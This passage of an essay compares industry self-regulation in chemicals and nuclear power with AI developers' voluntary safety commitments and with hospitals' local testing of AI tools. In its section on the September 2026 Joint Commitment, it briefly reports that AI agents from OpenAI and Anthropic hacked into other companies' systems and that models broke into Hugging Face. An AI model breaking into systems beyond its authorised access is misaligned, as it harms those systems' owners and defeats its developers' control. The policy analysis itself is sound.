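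In an invented example, membership in a self-regulation program costs any company 50,000 a year in fees and paperwork. The protection it gives against protests and lawsuits is worth 90,000 to a dirty company, which expects them, and 30,000 to a clean one, so only the dirty company joins. If an inspector made every member meet a standard that would cost the dirty company another 200,000, it would stay out or clean up. Outsiders could then infer that members meet the standard, which might make membership worth the cost to the clean company.

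Other scholars expected Responsible Care to work without penalties. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where poor performers might feel embarrassed, managers might adopt new values, and engineers might learn cheap ways to cut waste. These effects should be strongest at the worst companies, which have the most to learn. If these scholars were right, members should have cut their pollution faster than non-members.

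### How King and Lenox tested it

King and Lenox could check this because the federal Toxics Release Inventory has required American factories to report their releases of listed chemicals since 1987. They used ten years of reports from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

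A simple total would treat a pound of arsenic like a pound of rubbing alcohol. King and Lenox therefore divided each release by the amount that triggers emergency rules when a factory spills it, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic then counts 5,000 times as much. For each sector and year, they also estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit:

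E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

Here s is the plant's size, based on its number of employees, and the other terms come from the data. A plant's relative emissions are its actual weighted emissions minus E*, so a positive figure means the plant emits more than expected for its size and industry. A firm's score is the average of its plants' relative emissions, weighted by plant size.

Firms that were dirty by this measure were more likely to be members, and so were firms in dirty sectors. This looks like adverse selection, but large firms and well-known firms also joined more often. A company such as DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it may gain from joining regardless of what its competitors do.

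Members improved more slowly than non-members in a model that adjusted for size, sector and other differences. A fixed-effects model, which compares each firm with itself over time to remove lasting differences between firms, found no significant effect. But that estimate depends only on firms that joined or left during the study, and few did, so it is weak evidence that membership made no difference. King and Lenox also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully.

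The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period. That fall alone does not show that Responsible Care worked, because firms outside the program were also cutting their emissions. After 1990, non-members made cuts faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that Responsible Care drew critics' attention to the companies that had not joined.

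### Correcting for who joined

The programme can look much more effective in the raw figures. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. From 1990 to 2000, toxicity-weighted air pollution, adjusted for plant size, fell by an average of 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% among non-members. Over ten years, those rates compound to cuts of about 72% and 23%. But members were dirtier to begin with, and dirty plants often have easy improvements left to make.

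Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instruments to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from the effect of being the kind of firm that joins. An instrument influences whether a firm joins but does not otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. In their example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make the company more likely to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so if the Louisiana plant became cleaner, Responsible Care would be a likely cause.

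This reasoning fails if Dow's engineers develop a cleaner process in New Jersey and then use it in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested for such problems, though no test can exclude them completely. About a quarter of their sample came from firms with a single plant, which have no sister plants to use as an instrument. To include those firms in an analysis, they relied on other facts, such as whether a firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

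They found that membership did not reduce pollution on average. In several versions of the analysis, it raised air pollution by 7–9% while the average for all plants was falling by 6% a year, so joining cancelled out roughly a year of progress. Because the increase did not appear in every version, the safer conclusion is that members did no better than comparable non-members.

Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (2014) lists their study among those that found improvement among participants. Self-interest could explain the difference, because an explosion wrecks the owner's plant, while toxic fumes mostly harm people downwind.

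The programme also seems to have protected its members' shared reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical firm's accident harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less once the self-regulatory body existed. Companies could therefore get what they wanted from Responsible Care without emitting any less.

### Adding outside auditors

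The obvious weakness was the lack of outside checks, which the association eventually added. An early draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the new system, which began in 2005. Independent auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants to check that it has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress, but they don't require any particular level of emissions. The company has to renew its certificate every three years.

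The finished paper, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), compared members' plants with others before and after the change. It covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

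Certification may have changed less than it appears to have, because about half the members had already gone through a voluntary review by July 2000. That review had the same limitation. Nash explains that it checked whether a company had a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan was any good.

Audits of management systems are sometimes useful. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental standard, in which certified sites cut pollution more than uncertified ones. The American Chemistry Council still uses auditors. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 member facilities under third-party audit and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without the same figure for comparable non-members, nobody can tell how much of that fall is due to Responsible Care.

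According to Vidovic and colleagues, government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002, so by 2002 a company that followed the codes was mostly doing what the law required.

Chemical distributors, which store and deliver manufacturers' products, went further than the manufacturers in policing themselves. Nash reports that their association ended three companies' memberships in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside checker. It made on-site audits compulsory in 1998 and then removed nine more companies for refusing them. Distributors had a commercial reason to accept the audits. Under Responsible Care, manufacturers were expected to check their distributors, and the distributors preferred one common audit to a separate one from every supplier.

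Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. A manufacturer can stop doing business with a careless distributor, whereas a trade association loses fees when it expels a member. A large hospital group could similarly refuse to send patients to clinics that don't test their triage tools. But Nash's evidence is about who submitted to audits, and she notes that nobody had yet measured whether the stricter code made operations cleaner.

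### Inspectors from other reactors

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that owned American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other plants, visit each site, watch the crews at work and rate the plant. INPO doesn't make the ratings public, but it shows them to an assembly of the industry's chief executives, as Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO.

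The people who receive these ratings can act on them. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of its member utilities. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay starting them, until they had fixed specific safety problems. The industry's collective insurer also considers the rating when it sets a plant's premium. A poor rating therefore embarrasses a chief executive in front of peers and can cost the company money.

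Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the chief executives and to harsh but private reviews, rather than to federal authority. Rees gives federal authority more credit. King and Lenox report that he calls the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected the plant itself, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

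The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the government regulator's power to close plants mattered to self-regulation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, had pressed the plant's owner to improve for years, without much success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then severely criticised the company's senior managers, and the company's top two executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the plant was losing money every day.

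The usual evidence for INPO's success is that American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that difference is about 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year, so good operation paid for itself, which cutting toxic fumes often doesn't. But running time is only a rough guide to safety, and INPO was not the only influence on it. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place gives the plants' own teams most of the credit and also mentions the industry's insurer and its research institute.

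Every reactor owner joined INPO, so researchers cannot measure its effect by comparing members with non-members, as they did for Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this point about self-regulation in concentrated industries generally. The case for INPO therefore rests on histories like Rees's and on a trend with several causes. This evidence is weaker than the studies that found little benefit from Responsible Care.

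### Why reactor owners police one another

Rees's title refers to the risk that reactor owners share. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them and lead the government to close reactors whose owners had done nothing wrong. American law also requires every reactor owner to help pay for an accident if the damage exceeds the responsible plant's insurance. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill as concluding that an industry's reputation can depend on "its lowest-performing members".

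The owners were also few and alike. At the time of that report, 26 utilities ran reactors at 66 sites, and an engineer from one could understand what she saw at another. The utilities had less reason than most firms to keep secrets, because government regulation limited competition between them.

Inspections are worth paying for when an industry has few firms. Suppose one careless utility has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost each of the other 25 utilities 500 million. Their expected loss is 5 million a year each, or 125 million in total. Inspecting all 26 utilities at 1 million each would cost 26 million, which is well worth it even if the inspections find only one careless owner.

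Now suppose that 5,000 hospitals use AI triage tools, and a careless one has a 1% chance each year of a scandal that would cost every other hospital 10,000 in lost trust. Each hospital expects to lose only 100 a year because of it, and all of them together about 500,000. Inspecting every hospital at 50,000 a visit would cost 250 million. The hospitals would recover that only if at least one in ten were careless and the inspections stopped them all. (These figures are invented, and they leave out the patients, who might gain far more than the hospitals.)

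Chemical companies also had a regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforced pollution law throughout these years. But the association kept its members' self-assessments private, so the EPA could not act on poor ones. INPO, by contrast, could pass what it knew to an agency with the power to close the plant.

This may help explain why surveillance made self-policing work better in Short and Toffel's study but explicit threats did not. Reactor owners were under constant federal inspection, yet INPO seldom had to threaten anyone with the NRC. But the facilities Short and Toffel studied all answered to a regulator too, so their study can't show what happens to promises to self-police where there is no inspector.

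William Reilly, co-chair of the Deepwater Horizon commission, called INPO a great success as a complement to government, "not a substitute". The commission wanted the oil industry to police itself in a similar way, but recognised that its differences from the nuclear industry would make INPO hard to copy.

### Factories, reactors and AI deployers

Most AI deployers resemble the reactor owners even less than oil companies do. They range from hospitals to two-person recruitment agencies, and a hospital inspector would have little idea what to look for at an agency. When an agency's screening program rejects good applicants, its rivals may gain customers instead of losing the public's trust. The companies that build the most powerful models are much more like the reactor owners in number and expertise, but their pledges are a separate matter.

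Hospitals resemble nuclear plants more than recruitment agencies do. They already need official permission to operate, a nurse from one can judge how another runs its emergency department, and they are used to inspectors' visits. Those inspectors would have to watch staff use an AI tool at night, as INPO's teams watch reactor crews, because a review of written policies could miss a ward where nobody overrules the tool.

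A group could also form around a product instead of a trade. If 300 hospitals use the same triage tool, a fatal error at one raises questions at the other 299, and a fault in the tool puts them all at risk. Problems at one hospital therefore affect the others more than they would among 5,000 hospitals with different tools. The 300 hospitals could also use the same methods to check one another's logs and test results. The company that sells the tool could require them to take part, although it would be reluctant to lose a customer, just as a trade association is reluctant to lose a paying member.

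Outsiders would still need a way to tell whether such a group did any good. Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care because the law required both members and non-members to report what they released to the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI deployers have no equivalent inventory, so nobody can compare how often triage tools misjudge patients at hospitals inside and outside a safety programme. A law that required hospitals to count and publish those errors would make the comparison possible, even if it let hospitals choose their own safety practices.

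## AI companies' voluntary commitments to governments

Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced AI models have made a series of safety promises to governments. Developers made these promises and government officials brokered them, so they are not deployer norms. They are still relevant because they are the best-measured voluntary promises in AI, and because deployers depend on what developers test and disclose. A hospital can test its triage tool on its past patients' records, but it relies on the developer to find out whether the underlying model might break into other computers. Voluntary rules should also be more likely to work with the leading developers than with thousands of deployers, because the leading developers are few and expert, like the reactor owners who set up INPO.

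### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and other companies;
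- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can and can't do, along with the results of safety tests;
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- support work on major problems, such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

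*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examines what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. The commitments were too vague to score as written, so the researchers turned phrases from them into 30 yes-or-no questions. The commitment on risks to society, for instance, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. For each question, the researchers searched the company's own publications, partly with an AI search tool, and gave the company a point if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised. They did not count leaks, news reports or outside analysis.

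The average score was 53%, or about 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI did best with 83% (25 points) and Apple worst with 13% (four points), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, or eight of a possible 48 points across three questions and 16 companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned those eight points between them, and the other 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored nothing.

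The six top scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced models. Each scored at least 60%, so the other ten companies must have averaged less than 50%. Two of the 30 questions were about a forum for sharing information, and membership probably helped there, but those questions made up less than seven percentage points of the score. The members may have influenced one another, or they may have had the most safety staff and the most to publish.

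Wang and colleagues blame the poor results largely on the design of the commitments, which did not require anyone to monitor the companies or report publicly on what they did. The wording was often so vague that a company could not know what would count as compliance, and officials made the same requests of companies with very different businesses. The researchers recommend precise commitments suited to each kind of company, with evidence that outsiders can check, such as a report six months after signing.

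### What public evidence misses

A company can keep a promise without publishing evidence that it did. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. Suppose one developer follows 80% of the promised practices and publishes evidence for a fifth of those, while another follows 20% and publishes evidence for four fifths of those. Both score 16% on public evidence, so a customer who sees only the scores can't tell which developer follows more of the practices.

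Some companies may have scored low without breaking a promise. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other best models then available. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the promise to protect model weights hardly suits a company that mostly doesn't develop models.

High scores can mislead too, because they rest on companies' descriptions of themselves. In September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI, the top scorer, had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the models broke into Hugging Face (cited in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Those events came after the study's cut-off, so they don't contradict the score, but the scoring rules would have excluded such a report even if it had appeared earlier.

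The scores also can't show what the commitments changed. Many of the companies already did some red-teaming and paid for bug reports, and a company earned the same point for a practice whether or not the pledge was the reason for it.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The second Trump administration brokered its own agreement after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. (Later White House statements name SpaceX in place of xAI.) Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, are not among the six. The agreement has four points:

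1. Each company adopts internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team with enough authority oversees the controls and deals with the risks it finds.
3. Independent auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the findings and the company's response.

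President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". In the compliance condition, a moral obligation can add to b, and to v·r if outsiders can see who breaks it, but it adds nothing to p·s.

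The companies have a shared reputation to protect. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken about a week before they signed the voluntary safety pact, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Chemical makers were in a similar position when they created Responsible Care, which protected the industry's reputation without cutting its members' pollution.

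The agreement originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published a set of deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists as follows:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
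| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the agreement easier to check than the 2023 commitments, since a company either has an auditor by New Year or doesn't. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, which are due a month after it has to hire the auditor. If the auditor only checks whether a company follows those standards, a company with weak standards will pass easily.

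### Auditors hired by the companies they audit

As Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*, the agreement doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Customers could then mistake a favourable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system.

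A developer might prefer a weak audit, as a hypothetical example shows. A thorough auditor charges 3 million and has an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw, which would cost the developer 10 million in lost business once customers heard about it. A lenient auditor charges 1 million and has a 20% chance of finding the flaw. The expected cost is 3 + (0.8 × 10) = 11 million for the thorough audit and 1 + (0.2 × 10) = 3 million for the lenient one. The developer might still pay for the thorough audit to fix the flaw before it does damage, but the commitment doesn't require it to.

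Lenient auditors can also drive out careful ones. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market would stop firms that do poor work from undercutting those that do it properly. Both critics come from the auditing business, and Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits, so they have a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may conduct audits. But their argument doesn't depend on that interest, because a developer that picks and pays its own auditor has the same incentive regardless of who makes the argument.

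Some of the signatories have proposed stronger rules than the ones they signed. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares the policy statements of five large developers. Anthropic suggested assigning assessors at random, which would stop a developer from choosing a lenient one. OpenAI wants every state law on AI safety to require independent audits. Google prefers annual audits by established firms, which would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own stated process. Meta's statement doesn't mention external audits, although Meta signed the agreement that promises them.

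### Talks on a shared standards body

A common body could apply the same tests to every developer. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). The companies were modelling the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

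The law requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, a private body supervised by a federal agency, and FINRA can fine members or expel them from the business. An AI body without those powers would be closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years, when members could ignore the rules and stay in the trade.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies setting them. This is a serious objection to a body that the large developers would fund, since they could choose tests that they can afford and a small rival can't. Government supervision would reduce that danger, and so would giving seats on the body to smaller developers and businesses that use the models.

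Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the companies signed the Joint Commitment, which relies on each company's own auditor and board. Trump said at the time that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but named no members. In early November, Pielemeier and colleagues still listed Google's version of a shared body, the Federal AI Regulation Organization, among the companies' proposals. The government would supervise it and the industry would pay for it. Developers would certify their own models to this body before releasing a "significantly more capable" one. Google presents this as certification, with no general government power to block a release. That makes the proposed body weaker than FINRA at the time of release, when a developer has the most money at stake.

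The companies have continued to sign pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others agreed in December to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that followed a meeting with King Charles III.

### Whether self-regulation is enough

Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the agreement in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. He considers it in many ways a positive step, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. There are good general reasons to start with voluntary measures. Wang and colleagues, though critical of the 2023 commitments, point out that such measures let companies try out different methods, pursue goals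 other than minimising legal risk, and follow the same practices in countries with different laws.

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, took the opposite view in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, written for the Brookings Institution shortly before the signing. He stresses the need to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. Duball quotes a related argument from Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, that competition drives developers towards unsafe decisions and the public suffers the consequences. A company's board committee answers to the company, so it may reasonably approve a risk that falls mostly on other people.

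The two sides disagree mainly about what voluntary agreements lead to. If these agreements are trials that show lawmakers which rules work, as early airline standards did, Londono's optimism is reasonable, but the record so far supports Wheeler. The companies that signed in 2023 said they would keep their commitments until regulations covered the same issues. Three years later, with federal bills still pending and Trump opposed to legislation, the White House brokered another voluntary agreement.

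A company can let others examine its model without being accountable for what they find. Under an executive order on AI that Trump signed, developers may give the government limited access to new models for security tests before release. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), published in June after the order was signed, argues that such a review lets companies and officials exchange information about risks, but that organised self-regulation also needs standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to judge whether companies keep their promises. Its publisher, BBB National Programs, is a nonprofit that earns income from running self-regulation schemes for American businesses, but its list is a fair test of accountability.

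By that test, the Joint Commitment is somewhere in between. It adds outside evaluation, but each company sets its own standards, and none of the December deadlines is for publishing an auditor's findings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the government was also keeping its rulebook for AI developers private, which annoyed smaller developers. A public promise may still have some legal force. BBB National Programs notes that the Federal Trade Commission already acts against companies that make deceptive claims about AI, so a company that announced an audit it had never commissioned would risk enforcement.

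Desai wants executives who choose AI vendors to find out who audited a model, how qualified the auditors were, and which safeguards the audit covered or left out. The audit is likely to leave out much that a hospital needs to know. Auditors could correctly find that a model doesn't hack into other systems without checking whether it underrates chest pain in older patients, so the hospital would still have to test for that itself. A large hospital group could refuse to buy any tool unless it saw the audit report on the underlying model, which would give the developer a commercial reason to share it.

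## What organisations that deploy AI do today

Surveys show roughly how many American hospitals test AI tools on their own patients. There are no such figures for most other deployers. The evidence on them comes from interviews with people who build or run AI systems, companies' public documents and a few experiments.

### What has become routine inside companies

"Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work meant to keep AI systems fair, safe, explainable and respectful of privacy. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Many of the practitioners build AI systems, but their employers often deploy what they build.

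AI ethics work once depended on a few enthusiasts but is now part of some people's jobs. In earlier studies, developers often found bias by accident or looked for it only after a public scandal, and some thought their work raised no such issues. Studies since 2023 describe teams with their own procedures for testing whether a system treats groups differently. Some companies check AI tools against risk thresholds before deploying them. Staff elsewhere keep internal databases of failures that users report, and a few have documentation written into their performance targets. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

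The review can't show how many companies work this way. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to talk about responsible AI probably work for more careful employers. Later studies may also have recruited more specialists, which would make practice look more mature even if nothing had changed.

Americans were also the largest group of participants, although Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures. They count 130 studies with participants from the United States in one passage but give a share of only 38% in another. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Most of the research concerns older predictive systems, and it's unclear how well the findings apply to chatbots and agents.

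Lack of time and skill remains the main obstacle. More than 120 of the papers report that companies give this work low priority, and more than 120 report that even the people assigned to it often lack the expertise. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked measures to justify their model.

Fairness measures can conflict. Suppose 30 of every 100 older patients have a real emergency, compared with 10 of every 100 younger ones. A perfect triage tool flags 30 older patients and 10 younger ones. It passes a test that requires catching the same share of emergencies in both groups, but fails one that requires flagging both groups equally often. If a team runs both tests and reports only the result it prefers, it has learned very little about its tool.

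Existing law has not always led organisations to put their own AI rules into practice. A few studies in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, found organisations that formally required fairness testing but rarely provided people who knew how to do it. This is symbolic adoption inside a single firm, where managers announce a rule to their staff but don't fund the work it requires.

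### Acting before a law arrives

Companies also respond to laws before enforcement begins. Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of regulation often leads firms to write internal policies, create specialist roles and set aside money. Practitioners who want a budget tell their managers that the European Union's AI Act is coming, which works especially well in companies that already have a compliance department. European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI than others, and many traced their awareness to the EU's 2018 data-protection law, the GDPR. Privacy, where the law is best established, came first in all four studies that compared practitioners' priorities.

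An invented example shows why a firm might act before a law requires it to. Suppose building logging into a new system costs 20,000 and adding it later costs 60,000. If the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that a law will require logs, waiting has an expected cost of 30,000, so it builds logging in now. At 20%, the expected cost of waiting is only 12,000, so it puts logging off. The break-even chance is one in three. The expected penalty p·s in the compliance condition can therefore affect behaviour before any authority has the power to impose a penalty.

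Some apparently voluntary good practice may therefore depend on laws that companies expect. If legislators abandoned those laws, the practice could weaken even if existing rules stayed the same. However, the evidence comes mostly from interviews with practitioners, who may find it useful to cite expected laws to managers whether or not those laws determine the decision.

Several studies also found that teams invested more in responsible AI once the businesses or people using their products asked for it. In two of these studies, work on explaining a system's decisions gained support when customers visibly wanted it.

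### What smaller software teams check

Many AI products come from teams that adapt a model somebody else trained. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 such developers and a survey of another 86, and compares their concerns with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms.

The developers said they cared about safety. In the survey, 97% rated checking for problems in the data used to adapt a model as very or extremely important. But only five of the 18 interviewees described looking into a model's ethics or robustness when choosing one, and eight said they relied on the supplier's reputation.

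Survey respondents also rated how often they followed various practices, from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 (a critical priority):

| Practice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ensuring the quality of data | 3.25 |
| Following security practices | 3.24 |
| Testing the model's safety | 3.07 |
| Keeping clear documentation | 2.93 |
| Collecting users' feedback on safety | 2.86 |

The gaps are small, but the two practices that most help people outside the team scored lowest. Good data benefits the developer directly because it makes the product work better. Feedback mainly reveals problems that the developer then has to fix, and about 13% of respondents never collected it. One interviewee recommended documentation because a disclaimer could help a firm avoid responsibility for safety failures.

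Judging by the incident records, developers seem to worry too little about how people use their products. Irresponsible or unintended use, including over-reliance on the output, received the lowest importance score of the eight concerns, yet it played a part in 270 of the 874 incidents (31%). In a typical case, an employer automated layoffs without human oversight. Such mistakes are often the deployer's, and a developer may reasonably think that preventing them is someone else's job. Neither source is a representative sample. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people on Hugging Face to get 13 of their interviews, and the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and submitted.

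### When developers follow the rule and miss the point

If skill is the obstacle, a clear written policy might help. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested this with 194 graduate students, most of whom had worked or done research in software or data science. The students wrote two explanations of an AI device that screens eye photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a diabetes complication that can cause blindness. One was a general guide to the device, and the other explained an individual result.

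In the first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of a policy. Some got a single sentence from a White House document on AI rights, and others also got a detailed list of requirements. The versions gave different reasons for the policy, or none. The wording made almost no difference. Students mostly wrote down what came naturally to them, such as the model's accuracy, and often ignored the rest. Many claimed in a self-assessment that they had complied when they plainly hadn't.

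In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed list and were graded on whether they followed it. The guide was now explicitly for nurses, and the individual explanation for patients. Compliance rose for most requirements, but from a low base. Even with a grade at stake, only 47% explained how to report misuse or harm, and only 20% said which personal data the device had used.

The explanations remained hard to understand. Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of the explanations for patients in the first experiment, and 86% in the second, required knowledge of machine learning. One student printed a row of raw numbers from the software. Many highlighted parts of the eye image without saying what the highlights meant. One of the few good explanations was a short note that named the condition, described the risk and told the patient to see a specialist urgently. But grading led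 more students to cover how people would use the device and what could go wrong, especially in the guides for nurses.

The researchers did not assign students to the two experiments at random, since each ran in a different semester. Still, compliance didn't rise for a requirement that the second policy had dropped, which supports the view that grading caused the improvement. The students also had no nurse or patient to consult, as a team at a medical company might, so professionals would probably have lower failure rates.

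In the compliance condition, a penalty can make a deployer willing to accept the cost c, but it doesn't give the deployer the skill to do the work well. A hospital could satisfy a rule on telling patients about AI with a notice that no patient understands. Peer pressure has the same limit, because other hospitals can more easily see that a notice exists than whether it helps anyone.

### Hospitals that test and hospitals that don't

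Testing on local patients can reveal problems that a developer's figures do not show. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At their hospital, the program missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) uses a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to measure how many hospitals test their models. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias. Roughly 40% of all hospitals therefore used a model and had checked its accuracy locally, while 25% used one and had not.

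Hospitals with high profit margins were more likely to test locally, as were those that belonged to a larger group or built their own models. The compliance condition predicts this pattern if testing costs a small hospital about as much as a large one, because the small hospital has less money to pay for it and fewer patients to spread the cost over. Patients at poorer hospitals are therefore less likely to benefit from a local test, though they may differ most from the patients in a developer's data.

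The federal office for health technology later analysed the 2024 survey and reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. These numbers are much higher than Nong and colleagues', but the two analyses may have counted evaluations differently, so the difference isn't a reliable measure of progress. Use was still very uneven, with 86% of hospitals in larger groups using predictive AI compared with 37% of independent ones.

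Both sets of figures are self-reported by hospitals. A hospital that once compared a model's predictions with a few hundred records could truthfully say it had tested for accuracy. Even so, local testing is clearly an established practice among American hospitals. It's harder to say whether it is a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because the surveys didn't ask whether hospitals expect it of one another or think less of those that skip it.

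Suppliers could help hospitals that don't test their predictive models. Nong and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals with predictive models got them from the company that supplied their electronic patient records. In 2024 Epic, the largest of these companies in the US, released free software for testing models. This makes testing cheaper, as Let's Encrypt did for website certificates, but hospital staff still have to run the tests and decide what to do about bad results.

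### What buyers can learn about AI agents

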